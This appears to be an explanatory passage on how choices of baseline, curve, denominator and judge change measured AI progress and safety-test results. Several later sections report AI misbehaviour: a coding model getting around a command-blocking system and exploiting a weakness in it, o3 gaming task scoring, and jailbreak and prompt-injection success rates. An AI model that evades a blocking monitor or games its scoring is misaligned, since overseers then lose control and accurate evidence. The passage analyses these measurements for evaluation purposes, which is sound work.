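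Even the list price of one model can be ambiguous. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, listed it at $6 and $30. Epoch's method counts three input tokens for every output token, which gives $6 per million at Anthropic's prices. The analysis of METR's data averaged the two OpenRouter prices, which gives $18. A consistent threefold difference wouldn't affect a trend, but switching methods partway through a series would create an apparent jump in price.

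Adjusting for general inflation hardly changes the fastest price trends. At 3% inflation a year, it turns a 50-fold yearly fall into a 51.5-fold one. It matters a little more for Du's mid-tier prices, where it raises the yearly fall from 1.56-fold to 1.61-fold.

Comparisons with human wages are more sensitive to the choice of baseline. A model that costs 3% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer costs 9% as much as someone who charges $40 an hour. It costs 30% as much as a maintainer who charges $120 an hour but finishes in a tenth of the time. If the baseline stays fixed over time, the choice doesn't change the trend, but it does move the date at which AI appears to become cheaper than a person.

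## Choosing the models, dates and curve

After choosing a scale, an analyst has to decide which models to plot, when the series starts and ends, and what curve to draw through it. Each decision can change the apparent rate of progress even when the scores stay the same.

The simplest estimate compares two models:

points per year = (last score − first score) / years between their releases

The table applies this to ECI scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Every model in it set a record when it came out.

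| First model | Last model | Days between | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (136.64, September 12, 2024) | o3 (147.06, April 16, 2025) | 216 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| o1 (142.67, December 17, 2024) | o3 | 120 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| o3-pro (147.51, June 10, 2025) | GPT-5 Pro (150.29, October 7, 2025) | 119 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71, April 23, 2026) | 198 | 11.4 | 21.1 |
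| o1-mini | Claude Fable 5 (162.48, June 9, 2026) | 635 | 25.8 | 14.9 |

Epoch's straight line through all these records rises 14 points a year, but lines through shorter stretches of the same series rise between 8.5 and 21.1. Short periods also magnify measurement errors. If one score is off by a point, the estimate changes by 3 points a year over 120 days but only 0.6 over 635 days.

Time-horizon trends are even more sensitive to the choice of endpoint. METR estimated a time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time from there is 14 months if the series ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes, November 19), but 3.3 months if it ends five days later with Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes). METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so we can't tell from these data which rate is closer to the truth.

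The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same criticism of short stretches of METR's chart in general. This seems right for growth rates, but rankings are somewhat more reliable than the wide ranges suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon.

### Records, smaller models and release dates

Most charts of AI progress show only models that beat every earlier one. These charts track the best available AI but leave out the smaller models that many people use. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5 in August 2025 and three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Between those dates, the strongest version's ECI score rose by 12.0 points a year, the average score of the three by 14.2, and the weakest version's score by 16.4.

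A series of record scores also tends to include lucky measurements. If two equally capable models come out in the same month, the one whose score happens to be a point too high is more likely to enter the series. This raises the whole line a little, but it changes the slope only if the amount of luck changes over time.

Release dates can distort the slope too. Suppose a company finishes a model every 12 months, and each is 15 points better than the last. It holds the first for six months before release, the second for three months and the third for one. The releases are 9 and 10 months apart, so public data show progress of 20 and then 18 points a year, although the company was improving its models by 15 points a year. Including internal models helps correct this if the company uses the dates it finished them.

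### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, checked whether choices like these could explain the apparent acceleration. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It prepared the data for each in four ways:

- Records: only models that scored higher than every earlier release.
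- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- Daily maximum: the best score available on each day.
- Daily interpolation: the same, but with the score rising in a straight line between one record and the next.

The daily versions matter because companies release models at an uneven pace. If one company raises the record score by 10 points in a single release and another does so in ten small ones, the second adds ten times as many data points to the chart and has more influence on the fitted curve. Giving every day one value removes this extra influence.

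Epoch then fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of pace or both |
| Bent line | One straight line, or two that meet at a break | A change of pace if the data support one |
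| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability on a fixed date |

To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and measured its errors on later data. It then added one observation to the early data and repeated the process. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch measured errors over several periods but chose six months in advance as the main one.

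It also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points by leaving out one model at a time or, for the daily versions, one 10% block of days at a time. A curve stayed among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

The reasoning split predicted best on every metric except WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration. Reasoning models improved faster than other models and also made a one-time jump at the start. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

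Testing on later data strengthens the study, because a curve with many adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still predict badly. Some hindsight remains, because although Epoch hid the later scores from each fit, its researchers already knew about reasoning models when they chose to include a reasoning split. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

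### A bend in April or a jump in September?

Epoch AI's earlier breakpoint analysis of the 2024 acceleration fitted two straight lines that had to meet to the 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit had the lines meeting on April 8, 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

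That range ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The September 2026 analysis fitted separate lines for reasoning and other models, which don't have to meet. On September 12, 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older models' pace.

A fit whose lines have to meet can't show a jump, so it shows an earlier bend instead. Between April 8 and September 12, 2024, the bent line rises 6.6 points. The separate lines rise by a similar 7.4 points, with 2.7 from ordinary progress and 4.7 from the jump. The bend in April 2024 is therefore weak evidence that something changed that month.

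Epoch's separate line for non-reasoning models also has a problem, because its average pace of about 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one. The line starts with GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above it. The record rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came almost a year later. It then rose by 11.1 points between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, in the following year.

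Models without explicit reasoning also seem to have improved faster from early 2024, which partly supports the earlier bend. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so the flat year may have been less flat than it looks. Either way, reasoning models probably don't explain the whole acceleration.

### OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025

In a LessWrong post, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's 2024 break in trend came from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and overtook the others, so for a while the industry's record was almost identical to OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Because their original pace had been slightly faster than OpenAI's, Anthropic then caught up and took over the record.

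Epoch's September 2026 scores broadly fit this account. The table gives points per year between pairs of models.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 17.2 (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 16.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 11.0 (Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus) | 12.9 (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) |

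OpenAI's first figure is very low because the period starts with GPT-4, so the table exaggerates the size of its speed-up. The timing of each company's change is clearer. OpenAI's pace changed in 2024 and then held steady, while Anthropic's changed at least a year later.

nostalgebraist's main point is that two companies each doubling their pace once doesn't mean the frontier doubled its pace twice. If it had, the record would have been rising by about 28 points a year by 2026. It rose by 13.9 points a year from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and by 16.9 from there to Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2's record in November 2026 may be the start of a second bend, but it is a single model at the edge of the range that Epoch's trend predicted.

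The industry's record score can start rising faster even when no company is improving faster. Suppose company A's best model scores 150 and gains 10 points a year, while company B's scores 140 and gains 20. The record rises by 10 points in the first year, until B catches up at 160, and by 20 a year after that. A chart of the record would show the rate of progress doubling, although each company improved at a constant rate.

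The same effect appears in a milder form in revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's grew 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

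### Did Anthropic's models jump or start climbing faster?

METR's November 2026 assessment measured the break in Anthropic's trend using data that included unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The choice of analysis therefore affects the estimate at least as much as statistical noise does.

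The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

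A straight line that suddenly gets steeper isn't the only pattern that could produce these numbers. If the old trend is a + bt and the break comes at time T, a more general form for later scores is

score = a + bt + J + c(t − T)

where J is a one-time jump and c is the lasting increase in pace. Suppose a company's scores had been rising 15 points a year and then rise 29 points in the year after the break. The three rows below fit that year's total equally well.

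| | One-time jump (J) | New pace | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope only | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Jump and steeper slope | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Jump only | 14 | 15 | 15 |

Scores from within the year can help separate these patterns only if there are enough of them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart without trend lines, with only public models, with only the Opus family, and with Anthropic's largest family at each date (Opus, then Mythos). dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't fit the data. But a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well if the chart leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models.

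Two of the internal models add little information, because they share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models.

Epoch's public scores show the same pattern. The Opus family gained 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 and 17.5 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, which is 1.3 times as fast. Across all of Anthropic's models, the speed-up after Sonnet 4.5 is 1.7 times if the series ends with Fable 5, but only 1.3 times if it ends with Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier. More than half of the apparent acceleration in the public data up to June 2026 therefore comes from Fable 5. Anthropic's pace had probably increased, but a lasting doubling is less certain than METR's central estimate suggests.

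The cause is even harder to establish. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't responsible. nostalgebraist asks why the break isn't simply the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Under either explanation, the slope would steepen from late 2025. Later models could help distinguish them, because a one-time change in training methods should lead to a new steady pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the slope steepen further.

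### Curves that agree about the past

Forecasts depend even more on the choice of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's January 2026 data with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. All four fit about equally well, including on a measure of how well they predict results left out of the fit. The table gives the average predicted date at which models would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person one month or 125 years.

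| Growth in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (time horizons grow exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the nearer milestone and 31 months apart for the farther one. The straight line's 95% range for 125-year tasks, June 2031 to October 2033, still overlaps the quadratic's, July 2028 to March 2032. Another fitted curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the data provided no information about that date.

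A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the older models badly. When the author added those models, the curves still fit almost equally well, although every smooth curve fit poorly around a bend near the start of the newer data. The author hadn't tested a line with a break at that point, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch's study.

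These dates also depend on the required success rate. At 80% success, the straight line reaches one-month tasks of typical difficulty for their length in February 2029. For a random selection of one-month tasks, the date is October 2030, because a few very hard ones pull down the average. That 20-month difference is larger than the gap between the curves at 50% success. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random selection is the right standard, but suggested that the analysis exaggerates the spread in difficulty by treating experts' guesses about task lengths as measured times. The statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

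#### The S-curve that later models broke

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same kind of data also support a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. In the best fit, growth began to slow on June 6, 2025, which is the point where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling. METR estimated 91 minutes for o3 that April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 that July, so the halfway point was around 100 minutes and the ceiling around 200.

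Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. That estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with a 200-minute ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, four days before the date on the paper. The bottom of its 95% range was above 5 hours, which is inconsistent with that ceiling.

The fit looked so good partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. METR instead fits its exponential trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve overestimates a 160-minute horizon by 10% and a 5-minute horizon by 100%. The squared errors in minutes are 256 and 25, so the long horizon counts ten times as much. With logarithms, the squared errors are about 0.009 and 0.48, so the short horizon counts about 50 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest models, which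 have the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two kinds of fit by their errors in minutes isn't fair.

Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one can take over as the old one slows, so the product of their contributions can look exponential for years. In the fit, the base model's contribution began to slow in November 2024, and reasoning's contribution was due to slow in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute.

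METR's data on the same tasks can't test this forecast because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, that chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The ECI tests it indirectly. Its record rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, which is hard to reconcile with capabilities leveling off in July. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They are right about the fragility, since no curve fitted to past models can show whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

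### How far behind are open-weight models?

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models can use a gap in score or a lag in time:

- score gap = best closed score on the open model's release date − open model's score
- lag = open model's release date − date when a closed model first scored at least as high

The table calculates both from Epoch's September 2026 scores for four open-weight models from 2025.

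| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Best closed model at the time | Score gap | First closed model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20 | 139.7 | o1 (142.7) | 3.0 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 25 | 144.8 | o3-pro (147.5) | 2.7 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 29 | 145.0 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 5.0 | o3 (April 2025) | 5.5 |
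| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 4.2 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 |

Between September and November, open-weight models seemed to be catching up by score, with the gap shrinking from 5.0 to 4.2 points, even though their lag grew from 5.5 to 6.7 months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 1.1 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while the closed record rose by only 0.3. The lag grew because both open models scored between the same two closed records, so o3 was the first closed model to match each of them, and Kimi K2 Thinking was released later.

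If the closed record rises in a straight line, the two measures are linked by

lag in years = score gap / points gained per year

A 5-point gap is a lag of 10 months when the record rises by 6 points a year, but about 4 months when it rises by 14. If the record's growth sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, the score gap could therefore more than double while open-weight developers stayed the same number of months behind.

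The lag does not depend on how the index spaces its scores, but it changes in large steps. The 90% range for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score is 142.5 to 146.8. At the top of that range, o3 is still the first closed model to match it and the lag stays at 5.5 months, but at the bottom, o1 is the first to match it and the lag becomes 9.4 months.

The measured lag also depends on the test. METR's time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking was 54 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5, the longest of any closed model at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 56 minutes in February 2025, so the lag was 8.4 months on METR's tasks, compared with 6.7 on the ECI. A regulator estimating when a dangerous ability will be freely available needs the lag on tests of that ability. For a customer choosing between two models today, the relevant measure is the gap in performance on their own work.

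## Choosing the denominator for failures in safety tests

Safety tests count model failures, such as stating falsehoods or helping with harmful requests. Analysts divide these counts by several different denominators to get rates.

| Denominator | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | How often a person who asks a question gets a false answer |
| Answers given | How often an answer turns out to be false |
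| Questions not answered correctly | How often a model without the right answer gives a false one instead of declining |
| Claims made | How often a single statement is false |
| Attempts | How often one try at getting past a model's safeguards succeeds |
| Occasions on which the failure was possible | How often a model that could cheat does so |

Incidents in real use need other denominators, such as users or miles driven.

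### Three rates for the same false answers

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions. The old model gets 30 right and 35 wrong, and declines to answer 35. The new one gets 70 right and 24 wrong, and declines 6.

| False answers as a share of | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 35% | 24% |
| Answers given | 54% | 26% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |

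The number of false answers fell by about a third, but the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly fell by more than half, from 70 to 30, so false answers rose as a share of those questions. The new model is better for a user whose questions resemble the test. That share matters more to someone whose questions are much harder. If neither model could answer any question correctly and each kept giving false answers at the same rate, the old one would answer 50 in every 100 questions falsely and the new one 80.

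Real models show nearly the same pattern on a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide false answers (hallucinations) by all the questions a model did not get fully right. They also calculate an index:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best index at the time, 4.8. It got 36% of its answers right, so it must have got about 31% wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which means it got about 24% wrong. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 31% to 24% between the two models, while the hallucination rate rose from about 49% to 73%.

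Other sources use "hallucination rate" with other denominators. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes questions the model declined from one of its rates, which is therefore a share of answers given. In the system card (safety report) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI seems to divide by all questions, since a model's shares of right and false answers often add up to less than 100%. A chart that combined the three rates would not give a meaningful comparison.

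OpenAI's card also shows how answering more questions affects the count. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, while the newer o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right ones and more wrong ones.

Answering more questions can't fully explain o3's higher error rate. About 25% of the answers o1 gave were false. If the same share of o3's answers had been false, it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong, not 33%. In fact, 36% of its answers were false. One possible reason is that the extra questions it answered were harder ones that o1 had been right to decline.

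### Giving credit for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading encourages false answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday should still guess, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

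OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A chart of accuracy would show a slight drop, although wrong answers fell by almost two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, then

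expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%.

The Omniscience index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and this choice helps determine which model leads. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Their other published figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead if a wrong answer subtracted less than about half of what a right answer added. It might therefore suit someone who checks every answer, but Carbon would be safer otherwise.

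Readers can learn little from a low hallucination rate alone. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that knows almost nothing can reach such a rate by declining to answer. Even the index has this weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, though no real model came close to declining every question.

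Scores also depend on which questions the test includes. Version 1.1 dropped saturated questions, and most models' scores fell as a result, so the old and new scores don't belong in one series.

### More chances to fail

A long response contains many claims, and one false claim may be enough to spoil it. If each of k claims has an independent probability p of being false, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k

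Suppose an old model makes 5 claims per response and 2% of them are false, while a new one makes 20 claims and 1% are false. The error rate per claim has halved, but the share of responses with an error has risen from 10% to 18%.

OpenAI has published error rates both per claim and per response. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made 26% fewer errors per claim than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error. Figures from Aigazine show the per-claim rate falling more from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, by 27% (from 1.1% to 0.8%) compared with 21% per response (from 7.3% to 5.8%). The gap between the two rates can reflect response length, whether errors cluster in a few responses, and which errors count as major.

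The same formula applies when someone repeatedly tries to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows the chance of at least one success for three values of p, the chance that a single try works.

| Independent tries | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |

If a developer cuts the chance that a single attack succeeds from 10% to 1%, someone who tries once is ten times less likely to succeed, but someone who tries a hundred times will probably still succeed. The developer could report the same data as "ten times safer" or "still fails most of the time". The UK AI Security Institute avoids choosing a number of tries by measuring how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards.

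A model is usually more likely to fail on some harmful requests than on others, and this affects how much its failure rate rises with repeated tries. Suppose two models both fail on 10% of single tries. One has a 10% chance of failing each time on every harmful request, while the other always fails on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. After 50 tries at each request, the first will have failed at least once on about 99.5% of them, and the second on 10%.

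OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both per-query and repeated-attempt results for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant to hijack a model. In OpenAI's own test, robustness per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a threefold difference.

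The number of tries explains little of the gap between those two results. If tries were independent and equally difficult, an 18-fold improvement per query would still be about 14-fold over 15 tries. Most of the gap must come from the different attacks, or from some scenarios being much easier to attack than others. Because scenarios may differ in this way, the 8.5% alone doesn't determine Astra's rate for a single attempt. That rate would be about 0.6% if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but 8.5% if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the others.

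### When attack success rates are comparable

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately.

Their main example violates the first condition. An earlier study reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older method had only one response per request. Even if each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

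The researchers also tested the effect of repetition alone. On one model, a baseline with no special method succeeded on 83% of requests with 50 tries at each. In the original study, the single-try baseline succeeded on 31%, and the best of 17 methods on 88%. The settings and judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that extra tries could account for much of the apparent power of such methods.

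#### Judges that make different mistakes

The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response is harmful. The measured rate depends on two kinds of judging error:

measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here c is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and f is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems that appear to differ. The table shows the values of c and f that their example implies.

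| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses caught (c) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses wrongly counted (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Using the same judge for both systems, even one that is equally accurate on both, does not guarantee that their measured failure rates are comparable. If an analyst knows the share of real failures the judge flags (c) and the share of non-failures it wrongly flags (f) for each system, they can recover the true failure rate as (measured rate − f) / (c − f).

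Harmless responses wrongly counted as failures distort trends most when real failures become rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a model's true failure rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, the measured rate falls only from 2.8% to 1.2%. Progress appears to be stalling because most of the remaining measured failures are the judge's mistakes. Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem, since grading by exact match can reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

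#### Moving the threshold

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for how bad a response must be to count as a failure. In this invented example, the two rules give opposite trends.

| Share of responses with | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe content | 20% | 10% |
| Seriously harmful content | 2% | 3% |

If a developer used the first rule for the old model and the second for the new one, the failure rate would appear to drop from 20% to 3%, even though serious failures had become more common.

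The Astra card reports results at two thresholds for counting a failure. OpenAI tested what a coding model does after a second AI system blocks one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and exploited a weakness in the blocking system in 0.3%. OpenAI also warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new scores, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed.

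### Which occasions to count

A model can only cheat if the task gives it a way to. According to the o3 card, METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in about 1% of attempts overall, but in 5 out of 24 attempts at one task. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 attempts offer a way to cheat, and it cheats in 10 of them. It has cheated in 1% of all attempts and in 20% of those where it could. Adding another 1,000 attempts with no way to cheat would halve the first rate and leave the second unchanged.

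The second rate is better for comparing models' tendency to cheat, but someone has to decide which attempts offered an opportunity. A model may find a loophole that the test's designers missed.

Tests of harmful requests can also include cases where no failure was possible. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that helping with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a sign of weak safeguards, but answering an acceptable request isn't a failure.

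Selecting test cases from an old model's failures can make a new model look safer when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of all possible attacks, independently of each other. If the test consists of attacks that beat the old model, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new one 10%, so the new model looks ten times safer even though the two are equally safe.

OpenAI's fixed set of attacks on Astra has this feature, since attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this is why the older models' lower scores are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps show that Astra did more than learn to resist familiar attacks. But the older models are still at a disadvantage, so the test is better evidence that Astra resists these attacks than of how much safer it is than Sol.

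### Harmful help and needless refusals

A model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one, so safety tests also need to measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Combining this rate and the share of harmful requests it helps with into one error rate makes the result depend on the mix of requests. For a model that refuses everything, the combined error rate equals the share of test requests that are harmless.

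| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it helps with | 2% | 10% |
| Harmless requests it refuses | 8% | 2% |
| Overall errors if 90% of requests are harmful | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Overall errors if 1% of requests are harmful | 7.9% | 2.1% |

A stricter model looks better on a test made mostly of harmful requests and worse on ordinary traffic. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests let readers tell whether a model has become stricter or better at distinguishing the two. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both rates compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which greater strictness alone could not achieve.

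Refusals also complicate capability scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers scored Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. Artificial Analysis, which saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, included the older model's answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

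Suppose a model refuses 8% of tasks and solves 75% of the others. It scores 69% if refusals count as failures, 75% if the tester leaves them out, and 73% if the tester passes them to an older model that solves half of them. If the next model refuses less but is no more capable, its score will rise if refusals count as failures and stay the same if they are left out.

### When a test finds no failures

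A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
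|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In the o3 card, the category for extremist propaganda had only 30 prompts. o3 correctly refused all 30, while o4-mini refused 28 and so failed on 6.7%. o3's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the result is weak evidence that o3 is safer in this category.

The upper limit on the failure rate can also fall without any change in the model. A developer that finds no failures in 300 trials one year and none in 3,000 the next can lower its limit from 1% to 0.1%. It then knows more about its models, but it hasn't shown that they became safer.

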